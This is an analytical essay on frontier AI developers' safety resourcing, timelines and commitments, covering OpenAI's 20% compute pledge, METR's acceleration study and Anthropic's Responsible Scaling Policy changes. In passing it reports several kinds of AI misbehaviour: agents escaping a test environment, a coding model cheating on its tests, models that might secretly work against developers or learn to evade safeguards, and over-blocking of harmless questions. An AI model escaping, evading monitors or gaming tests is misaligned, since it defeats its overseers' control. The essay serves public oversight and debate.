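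In July, five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) asked Altman whether OpenAI would honor its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research. If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what the percentage was. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered that OpenAI would keep its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research "over multiple years". Altman wrote in an August 1 post, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, that "as we said last July", OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company".

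Altman was right that the pledge did not belong to one team. OpenAI's announcement the previous July called the Superalignment team the company's "chief basic research bet" but said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, so people who later described the 20% as the team's own budget were claiming more than OpenAI had written. But the announcement pledged the compute for aligning superintelligence, a narrower purpose than "safety efforts". That phrase also covers OpenAI's existing work to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse, bias and disinformation, which the announcement treated as separate from the new team's work.

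Altman's version also left out "to date" and the four-year limit. Without those words the promise sounds larger, since 20% of a growing total is far more than 20% of an old one. But it is also much easier to keep, because OpenAI could count a filter that stops ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice toward the 20%. Bloomberg's account of the reply includes no figure for what OpenAI had spent by then, which the senators would have needed to judge either version.

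### What the three developers state now

The developers' current statements about resources include no successor to the 20% pledge. As critics point out, none of their plans specifies what share of AI labor will go to safety.

| | Compute | Staff | AI labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety monitoring adds about 20% to compute costs; no share for alignment research | No number for alignment; outside assessors work inside the company | Agent use across all research, with no separate figure for alignment |
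| Anthropic | No share; at least six weeks' delay to its next model, partly to improve alignment | No number for alignment; METR has a team inside the company | 14 days in which a new model may do safety research but not capabilities research |
| Google DeepMind | No share | No number | No share |

OpenAI's two 20% figures are easy to confuse. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported the newer one in August, after the attack on Hugging Face. This compute is used to monitor models while they work. Monitoring may stop an agent from breaking into another company's servers, but it is not research into how to make the next model honest. If the overhead applied to everything a company ran, monitoring would take 20 units of compute for every 100 units of other work, or about 17% of the total. The company could then truthfully report that a sixth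 of its compute went to safety without running any alignment experiments.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists more security work. The company trains models in sandboxes cut off from the internet, monitors every internal use of its frontier models that involves tools, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. This work is necessary, especially for a company whose agents have already escaped once, but a company could spend more on it while spending less on alignment research. The same applies to staff. An engineer who protects a model from theft makes everyone safer but doesn't make the model better aligned, so a company that moves people to "safety" needs to specify whether they will work on security or alignment.

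Developers can also put resources into safety by pausing other work. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, relays OpenAI's statement that it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, even though this hurt its competitive position. A pause delays development, but the chips it frees don't necessarily go to safety work. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, most of the freed compute went to other models.

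Separately, OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its models from inside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will send six people for four months, and that OpenAI will give them models, training data and the compute they need for their own tests. They will examine whether a model could secretly work against its developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

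OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for settling disputes, publishing results and disclosing conflicts of interest. The assessors can tell the public whether OpenAI's safeguards work, but their job is not to do OpenAI's alignment research. Grants to universities also don't show how much work a company does itself. The Future of Life Institute sensibly scores support for outside researchers separately from a company's own safety research, so that a generous grant program can't hide a small internal team.

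### What a safety share would include

Suppose a company uses 1,000 units of compute a year. Its alignment researchers use 20, tests of new models before release use 50, monitoring uses 130, and training an automated AI researcher that will also work on alignment uses 200. The company could report a safety share of 2%, 7%, 20% or 40%, depending on how far down that list it counts. These numbers are invented, but a real company would face the same choices, and there is an argument for each answer.

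The automated researcher is the hardest item to classify. OpenAI could count all the compute for training it as alignment work, since it expects the system to do alignment research, or none of it, since it would build the system anyway. Much older research is also hard to classify. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made chatbots better products as well as better aligned. If Pachocki is right that the two usually advance together, there may be no clean way to separate them.

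Shared infrastructure also makes it hard to measure how much a developer spends on alignment. Alignment researchers study models trained by other teams, on clusters and software shared across the company. Leaving out the cost of training those models makes alignment spending look small, but including part of it requires someone to decide how much. Some tools also have more than one use. For example, a simulated office in which a model has the chance to cheat can be used both to test its honesty and to train a better office assistant.

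One possible rule is to count work as alignment research only if the company would not have done it anyway to sell its products. Research on whether a model hides its aims from its monitors would mostly count, while teaching a chatbot to be polite to customers would not. The rule doesn't work for failures that also bother customers. A coding model that cheats on its tests is both a bad product and a warning about alignment, and a company would try to fix it for either reason.

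A pledge of a percentage of compute also needs a defined total. A company may use most of its chips to answer customers' requests and the rest for research. If research uses 40% of the company's chips and alignment gets 10% of that, alignment gets 4% of the total. The company could accurately report either 10% or 4% in a press release.

### Whether a share is worth promising

Even a well-defined share of compute measures what a company spends, not what it learns. Ten experiments that fail through carelessness would count ten times as much as one of the same size that succeeds. A team with a quota might also run low-value experiments at the end of each quarter to fill it. Joe Carlsmith has pointed out that alignment experiments often need less compute than capabilities experiments. If the field is short of good ideas and experienced people, more compute will not help much.

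Altman and Brockman's promise to match safety work to the stakes of each model implies that a company should put more resources into safety as its models become more dangerous, and in an emergency it may have to put in nearly all of them for a few weeks.

A protected budget might cut safety researchers off from the people who build the models. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes of The Information made a case for merging the Superalignment researchers into OpenAI's general research, though he granted that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority.

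The alternative is to judge results. Hours after Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing in November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. The rule would apply regardless of how much compute a company had used to reach that level. InfoCom reports that it would let companies keep building more capable models without putting those that take more precautions at a disadvantage.

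Judging results would clearly be better if people knew how to do it, but for alignment they mostly do not, as recent audit failures showed. Altman and Brockman propose using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help set the capability levels, but Pachocki concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published values, which come from its internal code. For the first level, OpenAI wants to focus on whether people can monitor the model, which would not show whether anyone had learned to align the next one.

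While results are this hard to judge, spending is one of the few things outsiders could verify. A minimum share would also have given the Superalignment team something to cite when the company turned down its requests. The minimum need not be rigid, because a company required to spend at least 10% could spend more in an emergency and could publicly explain spending less.

Automation makes the case for a minimum allocation of compute to alignment much stronger. The 25 members of the Superalignment team could read, argue and plan without many chips, but AI agents cannot do anything without chips. Carlsmith's point about experiments that need little compute applies only to the experiments, and the agents that design, run and discuss them also need compute. If agents do most of a company's research and alignment gets 1% of the compute that runs them, alignment has about 1% of the company's researchers.

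More agents also produce more work for people to check. If a company assigned a fifth of its agents to alignment but kept the same few people reading their papers, it would mostly build up a backlog or stop reading carefully. OpenAI's 2023 pledge covered only compute, which is not enough when people have to review what thousands of agents write.

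## Whether the stated dates leave time for the safety work

Checking what thousands of agents write takes time as well as staff. How much time people will have depends on when AI takes over most AI research and how much safety work developers have finished by then. The table lists the developers' dates in order, including those of goals they have already met. It also includes two alignment goals they no longer pursue, because no other alignment goals ever had a date.

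| Date | What should happen | Who set the date | Kind of statement | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | AI works as a research intern | OpenAI | Target, met by OpenAI's own measure | Capability |
| October 1, 2026 | Uphold Claude's Constitution | Anthropic | Target, retired on October 19 | Safety: alignment |
| December 15, 2026 | Publish a proposal on embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Target | Safety: policy |
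| January 1, 2027 | Equal or beat outside testers at getting past safeguards | Anthropic | Target, met in October 2026 | Safety: misuse |
| January 1, 2027 | Investigate attempted misuse with little or no human help | Anthropic | Target | Safety: misuse |
| January 1, 2027 | Keep central records of critical AI development and search them with AI | Anthropic | Target | Safety: monitoring |
| January 2027 or later | Start pretraining the next model | Anthropic | Target, moved from November | Capability |
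| January 15, 2027 | Publish a framework for the pace of AI development, or explain why not | Anthropic | Target | Safety: policy |
| Early 2027 | AI could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams | Anthropic | Expectation | Capability |
| July 1, 2027 | Finish a strong majority of a list of security improvements | Anthropic | Target | Safety: security |
| July 2027 | Solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence | OpenAI, in 2023 | Target; OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 | Safety: alignment |
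| March 2028 | AI works as an automated AI researcher | OpenAI | Target | Capability |
| 2030 | Very capable AI is plausible | Google DeepMind | Expectation | Capability |

None of these dates is a commitment. Anthropic's firmer promises are for work at regular intervals, such as a risk report every three to six months. OpenAI's remaining dates all concern capability, while most of Anthropic's concern safety. Google DeepMind has given only a forecast.

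The safety goals still in effect cover theft, misuse, monitoring and policy. They would be worth meeting even if every model were well aligned. But no developer currently has a date for showing that it can align a more capable model, or that its AI systems can do trustworthy alignment research.

A few dates fit this pattern less well. Anthropic's red-teaming goal had a date and a measured result, and Anthropic met it early, but the goal concerned misuse rather than alignment. The start of pretraining is the only capability date that a developer has publicly postponed for safety. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, Anthropic used the delay to assign more staff to security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems.

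Rohin Shah estimates that people could use models' written reasoning to monitor them for about four more years, until around 2030. OpenAI can already rely less on this kind of monitoring as a safety tool.

OpenAI may have no dated safety goal, but it is putting more people on safety. It reported in November that the documented workweeks its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. Some of the growth came from new staff and some from researchers who changed fields. Outsiders can't tell from this growth when any of the work will be ready.

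### How fast AI research is speeding up

The best outside evidence on pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the team found scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old pace, that year's progress would have taken about two years.

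The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two of METR's own reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more dramatic than it is. METR saw nothing that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study.

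Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, explained that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that researchers also use compute to test ideas, and that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to give them more of it. He uses a model in which

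software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labor, including the work of AI agents, if compute stays the same, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. Once Tadepalli counts the extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. If he is right, the developers' dates depend heavily on how many chips they give to experiments, which a company or a government could limit.

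*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. To lead a task, Claude must do most of it from high-level instructions while people supervise. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, then sorted them into detailed categories. Claude studied how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own, but it at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

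If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). So if METR's estimate is right, Claude must also speed up much of the work that people still lead, or extra compute must explain part of the gain. The share of tasks may also be a poor guide to the share of time. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

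METR's better-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure above that level. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that the tasks focus on software engineering because success is clear and an agent can check its own work. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is always much shorter and is more useful for deciding which tasks to give a model without review.

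In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the length of task models can complete half the time doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, successors to a model that managed 16-hour tasks in March 2026 would manage 160-hour tasks, a month's work, between April and June 2027. They would still fail half their attempts at tasks that long, and alignment research often lacks the clear criteria for success that these tasks have. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed to finish most real four- to eight-hour research tasks on their own.

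### Forecasters are predicting different things

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's result as several months ahead of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The scenario was one plausible path rather than a median forecast. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

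The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, gives much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Much of the gap exists because the forecasters are predicting different milestones.

| Who | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI that fully automates or dramatically accelerates the work of large, top research teams | Plausible as soon as early 2027 |
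| Mowshowitz, by what he calls a naive extrapolation | Full recursive self-improvement | Possibly within a year of November 2026 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher that works under human supervision | March 2028 |
| Shah | AI barely on par with human AI researchers | Perhaps the mid-2030s |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it arrives before 2100 |

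The word "every" makes the institute's definition very demanding. An AI system that could run a research laboratory but drafted worse contracts than a good lawyer would not meet it. The institute's experts could therefore be right about 2050 even if OpenAI meets its 2028 target. The institute also thinks recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Shah's estimate concerns AI research, so it conflicts with OpenAI's target much more directly.

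### If AI automates research in early 2027

Suppose that Anthropic's models can do the work of its top research teams by March 1, 2027. If Anthropic meets its targets, it will by then have published its two policy documents, automated its misuse investigations and built its central records. The records would be two months old, so Anthropic would have had little time to learn what normal activity looks like in them. It needs to know this to recognize an agent that is tampering with experiments.

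The security improvements would come four months too late. They are meant to protect models and training from attackers, and a hostile state would most want to steal a model that can replace top researchers. Marius Hobbhahn wanted very strong security in place by this point. At twice the old pace, those four months would also bring as much capability progress as eight months used to.

Anthropic will not start pretraining its next model before January, so a model that could do this work in March would probably already exist. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased Anthropic models finished training between July and October. Any alignment improvements Anthropic makes during the delay might therefore reach the first automated researcher only through further training, and would mainly benefit the model after it.

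The capability may already have arrived. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic in May for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI automated it fully. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, went further, saying that Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold "has already been crossed" (quoted by Mowshowitz).

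If a doubling counts as dramatic, which is a matter of judgment, Anthropic reached this point before finishing any of the five goals now in its roadmap. In November, McCandlish promised a report within weeks on Anthropic's status under its own policy.

Anthropic's 14-day wait would add little time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI began improving itself. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six waits of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants governments to require would total 12 to 18 months. Amodei replies that even a short wait keeps a new model from starting on its successor at once.

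Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks even a year or so would be too short. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project do not believe that people will know with high confidence how to align superintelligence within a year or two, even if AI accelerates the research. They expect that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an international agreement. They base this on their judgment of how hard alignment is, which no measure of pace can confirm. But developers that disagree have not said when they expect the alignment result that would prove them wrong.

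### If it takes until the 2030s

If Shah's estimate of a decade is closer to the truth, the dates for all of Anthropic's present goals will have passed years before AI can replace its researchers. Some of the work would go to waste, since a monitoring system built for the agents of 2027 might not suit those of 2035. Shah could then reasonably argue that his team was right to spend its time on current models instead.

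If the stated dates prove too early, most of the safety work would still have been useful, because the dangers it addresses have already appeared. Attackers misuse Anthropic's models, and OpenAI's agents have escaped from a test environment. The greater harm would be to credibility, because governments and the public may pay less attention to the next warning if March 2028 passes without an automated researcher, or early 2027 without anything resembling one. People who had reorganized their work around the earlier date would also have reason to be annoyed.

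If companies chose to slow down, some people could also die because a cure came a few years too late. Amodei (2026) argues for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but points out that his own father died of a disease that researchers later learned to cure.

If AI that can do alignment research arrived later than developers expect, they would have more time for the safety work that has no date. They might not use that time, since OpenAI gave itself four years to solve superintelligence alignment and disbanded the team after less than one. A developer that expects such AI too early mostly does some work too soon. That is a smaller mistake than expecting it too late and having a system that can do the research before anyone knows how to check it.

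### Whether publishing capability dates helps

A public date gives outsiders time to prepare and lets them compare a company's hopes with its results, as OpenAI's date for the research intern did. The time matters most to governments, because a legislature may need a year or more to write and pass a law, and is hard to persuade to start without some idea of when the law will matter.

The comparison is much harder for Anthropic's delay because the original date was private. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the November date for pretraining or will see the work begin. However, the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October, before selling shares to the public, already mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement there carries legal risk, so the author believes that Anthropic did move something. If Anthropic had published the November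 date earlier in the year, outsiders would at least have known which date it had given up.

The argument against publishing a date is that it may make rivals hurry. If one company announces an automated researcher for March 2028, another may conclude that the goal is feasible and that arriving second would be disastrous, and cut short its safety testing to get there sooner. The first company then sees its rival speeding up and does the same. A government could also react this way. Altman and Pachocki themselves write that the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape".

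This probably happens to some extent, but it is difficult to separate the effect of a date from that of everything else rivals already follow, such as releases, hiring and spending on chips. A date also reveals much less than the technical details that Anthropic had METR remove. The argument applies more strongly to targets than to expectations, because a company that publishes a target tells rivals it is trying to reach it.

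A date can also put pressure on the company that set it. OpenAI wrote in September that whether and how to proceed toward recursive self-improvement must depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices. The same post repeated the March 2028 target without any such condition, although OpenAI had just paused part of its training after the attack on Hugging Face. The pause shows that the target has not overridden safety in every case, but outsiders cannot tell whether slow progress on alignment would lead OpenAI to move the date.

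The 2026 calls for a slower pace have changed these dates very little. Amodei asked in September for slower capability progress so that work to reduce risks could keep up, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. Pachocki wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Since then, Anthropic has moved one capability date by at least six weeks, and OpenAI has kept its target for the automated researcher.

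Companies that want to slow down together would need public capability dates so that they could agree on what to postpone and check whether the others had done so. OpenAI's public target of March 2028 is more useful for this than a date known only to its staff, provided that OpenAI defines the system it is supposed to have by then.

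## Whether developers should commit in advance or stay flexible

OpenAI can move its March 2028 date at any time, because the date is only a target. Outsiders could rely more on promises that were hard to drop, and many people who worry about AI have pressed developers to make them. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind thinks such promises are a mistake.

### Shah's case against commitments

Shah told Wiblin that making a commitment is like Odysseus tying himself to the mast so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. He objects that researchers keep changing their minds about what is best to do.

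Shah's example concerns automated alignment research itself. Two or three years before the interview, people liked the idea of adding more writing about alignment, such as research papers and LessWrong posts, to pretraining data, because a model that had read more about alignment would understand it better and could then help with the research. Shah said that opinion is now closer to the opposite, and that researchers would rather filter such texts out. A model that has read a lot about malicious AI may learn to play that character, and could slip into it after careless later training or an unlucky prompt. It may also learn in detail which safeguards developers plan to use, which would help a misaligned model evade them. A company that had committed to adding these texts would now have to break that commitment or train its models in a way its own researchers thought unwise.

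This is a strong argument against promising to use a particular method, but a weaker one against promising a budget or a report. If a company had promised to publish how it handles alignment texts and why, it could have reversed its practice without breaking the promise.

Shah's biggest objection is that commitments don't work. When people ask for one, they usually imagine a blog post, and a company can back out of a blog post. He pointed out that Anthropic used the word "commit" freely in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and later weakened much of that language. Google's first safety framework never used the word, and critics called the framework unambitious. Shah thinks it gave the public a more accurate picture of what Google would do, and he trusts Google's statements more than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. However, a company that promises little will seldom break a promise,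 and Shah works for Google.

He also distrusts rules in general, because people write them before they have seen the evidence. A clever company will get around a loose rule, and a strict one may be so burdensome that companies refuse to accept it. If a company must run new safety tests whenever a model uses four times as much computing power as the last one it tested, it could stop at 3.9 times to avoid the tests. If it had to run every test each week instead, its staff would have little time to design better ones. Anthropic had a milder form of this second problem. In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic explains that it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six in October 2024, because the shorter interval forced teams to prioritize frequent testing.

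### What outsiders gain from a promise

Wiblin gave several reasons for making commitments anyway. One is the temptation to drop precautions under competitive pressure. A company can easily say in a quiet year that people will review everything its AI researchers produce, but keeping up that review is much harder in the month when a rival is about to release a better model.

Another reason to commit in advance is coordination. If two companies would each pause for three months of safety work if the other did too, neither will pause unless it believes the other will. Commitments also help people who don't trust a company's staff, or can't tell whether they should. These people need something specific to ask for, and Wiblin observed that it is very hard to communicate a promise to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be.

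Shah would rather have outsiders check what companies are doing now. That would help people who distrust a company, but not a rival that needs to know what the company will do next quarter. A commitment in a blog post may not help that rival much either. OpenAI, for example, promised 20% of its compute to its Superalignment team, but the team never got close to that share.

Shah's objections are partly in tension, because a promise that a company can drop at will should do little harm when it goes out of date. Anthropic's policy suggests that a promise can still be both easy to drop and harmful. Anthropic eventually abandoned its central pledge, but by then the pledge had affected its work in ways that some of its staff thought harmful.

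### What happened to Anthropic's pledge

From September 2023, Anthropic's policy required it to have stricter safeguards ready if a model crossed a set level of capability, or else pause. GovAI notes that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

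Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. The table shows the main changes.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses, unless a rival goes ahead without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic promises to delay only if it has a significant lead, or if all competitors with similar models have strong safeguards that it does not yet match |
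| Theft of models by state hackers | Anthropic must guard against it at higher thresholds, which it never defined in detail | Anthropic recommends this protection for the whole industry but does not promise it alone |
| Next threshold for automated AI research | AI can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | AI could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| What Anthropic owes at that threshold | A case that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level | Work toward its roadmap goals |
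| Regular reporting | A report on each new model | The same, plus a report on overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic did not weaken the protections it already had. It gave up the promise to pause until it had built the next ones.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, it had found its thresholds much harder to apply than it expected. For example, its models began passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly and were prioritizing competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. RAND considers its highest security level "currently not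 possible" and thinks reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic also argued that if a careful company pauses alone, the least careful ones may set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, stressed a different problem in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop alone, which would have hurt the company badly and, as far as he could see, done little for the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but he wanted the pressure removed.

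He also thinks people work harder toward goals they might reach. He says he would run a faster 5K trying to beat his own record than trying to beat the world record. Protection against state hackers had seemed daunting and abstract to Anthropic's staff, who did not know how to start on it.

### What the critics say Anthropic broke

Mowshowitz objects that people had relied on Anthropic's promise. He accepts that Anthropic was better off announcing the change than quietly breaking the promise later, and he does not say it should pause just because it once said it would. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger has since said he meant that the conditions were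 clearly defined, not that they would never change.

The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh added that Anthropic had used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, disputed parts of this but agreed that many employees, including himself, had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, which he called poor judgment. Karnofsky also holds Anthropic responsible for that impression.

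Mowshowitz also finds faults in the new text. Anthropic's promises cover cases where it leads or its rivals are careful, but not the most likely case, where a close rival has weaker safeguards. Anthropic no longer has to meet a fixed requirement before it releases a model. Mowshowitz worries that a company with no obligation to pause may stop maintaining the practical means to do so.

Shah thinks the mistake was the original strong wording of Anthropic's policy. Before version 3.0 appeared, he said of earlier softening that removing the wording had probably made Anthropic more effective, including at safety. GovAI was at first rather negative about version 3.0 but came to a similar view, because a company that has a pledge it will not honor has a reason to understate its risks. GovAI still thought that a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a report admitting high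 risk will not draw the same reaction.

This history strongly supports Shah's claim that a company can drop a commitment made in a document it controls, but it also shows that such a commitment can have effects before it is dropped. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's defenses against people trying to get help with biological weapons would be weaker without something like the old policy. The old text was also hard to change. Karnofsky pushed for a new version for about a year, and the company drew harsh headlines when it came out. The next revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), took effect only 37 days after version 3.0, though a revision can tighten a policy as well as loosen it.

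Mowshowitz promised in April that if Anthropic paused for an extended period at significant cost, he would publicly admit he had been wrong about it. In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, although no commitment required it to. This is some evidence that a company that stays flexible can still slow down, but six weeks is a short pause, and Anthropic chose the timing and length.

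### Triggers in place of dates

With a trigger, unlike a date, the company does not have to guess when a danger will arrive. The best example is Anthropic's protection against biological and chemical weapons. In 2023 Anthropic promised stricter safeguards for models that could help people with modest skills make such weapons. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, citing TIME, reports that Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger these safeguards in May 2025. As its title shows, the post is critical of how Anthropic handled the policy.

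Suppose Anthropic had instead promised these safeguards by a fixed date. If the date had been January 1, 2026, Claude Opus 4 would have been on sale for about seven months without them. If it had been January 1, 2024, Anthropic would have spent more than a year screening conversations with models that posed much less risk, and annoying biologists by blocking their harmless questions. The trigger brought in the safeguards with the first model that seemed to need them, twenty months after Anthropic wrote the policy.

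The wording of the commitment also mattered. Since October 2024, Anthropic had required itself to show that its models were safely below the threshold, so it had to act when it could no longer show this. Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months later, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A trigger that required proof of danger would therefore not have applied.

Habryka doubts that the safeguards achieved much, because he thinks a determined person can get past almost any model's safeguards in about ten hours. He said he had spent only about five hours thinking about the question. If he is right, the trigger still led to the promised action on time, but the action was too weak.

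Anthropic's trigger for automated AI research has worked much less well. Version 3.0 sets it at a model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". METR's October 2026 study of Anthropic seems to measure exactly this, since it found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast over the past year as before.

But the trigger concerns what a model can do, so someone must first estimate how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR credits AI with about 80% of it. If that share applies evenly, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which is below the line. At the upper end of METR's uncertainty range, where scores grew 2.8 times as fast, the same calculation gives about 2.4, which is above the line. If extra compute explains more than half of the speed-up, as Tadepalli argues, the central estimate falls below 1.5. METR's comparison period also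 differs from the years 2018 to 2024 in Anthropic's policy. People could therefore honestly disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the line.

The measurement also came late. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be "far from" able to fully automate research in fields such as AI, and hoped to develop new tests because models were starting to score near the top of the existing ones. Five months later, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already passed an early-warning threshold. A company could need more than five months just to hire and train people to check its AI researchers' work.

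If reaching a trigger means stopping work, a company that judges the trigger for itself also has a strong reason to conclude that it has not reached it, which is the pressure Karnofsky described. Anthropic reduced that pressure by making the consequences milder, but the trigger now requires less of the company when it applies. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that he feared a "frog-boiling" effect under the new policy, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

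### Commitments to process and disclosure

A company can also commit to how it will make decisions and what it will publish, while leaving the choice of safety methods open. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises risk reports, yearly outside review and a way for staff to report violations anonymously. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its rivals' models are just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the decision to go ahead. None of these promises would have become outdated when opinion changed about alignment texts in training data.

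GovAI thinks Anthropic could have gone further with little downside. It suggests that Anthropic set a minimum level of staffing or investment for the roadmap's goals, and require board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability. The minimum would address the critics' complaint that no developer has promised a share of its resources to alignment. Shah's objections apply less to a minimum budget, because researchers could still choose what to study.

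Shah told Wiblin that he thought commitments to share information were better than most other commitments, but that he could easily imagine one backfiring. The results of tests of whether a model can help with weapons of mass destruction are dangerous in themselves, and an outside evaluator may protect them less well than Google does. A company may also have good reason to keep its training methods from spreading to less careful developers. These are reasons to limit who sees such details, but much weaker reasons to conceal how much a company spends on alignment or who approved a release.

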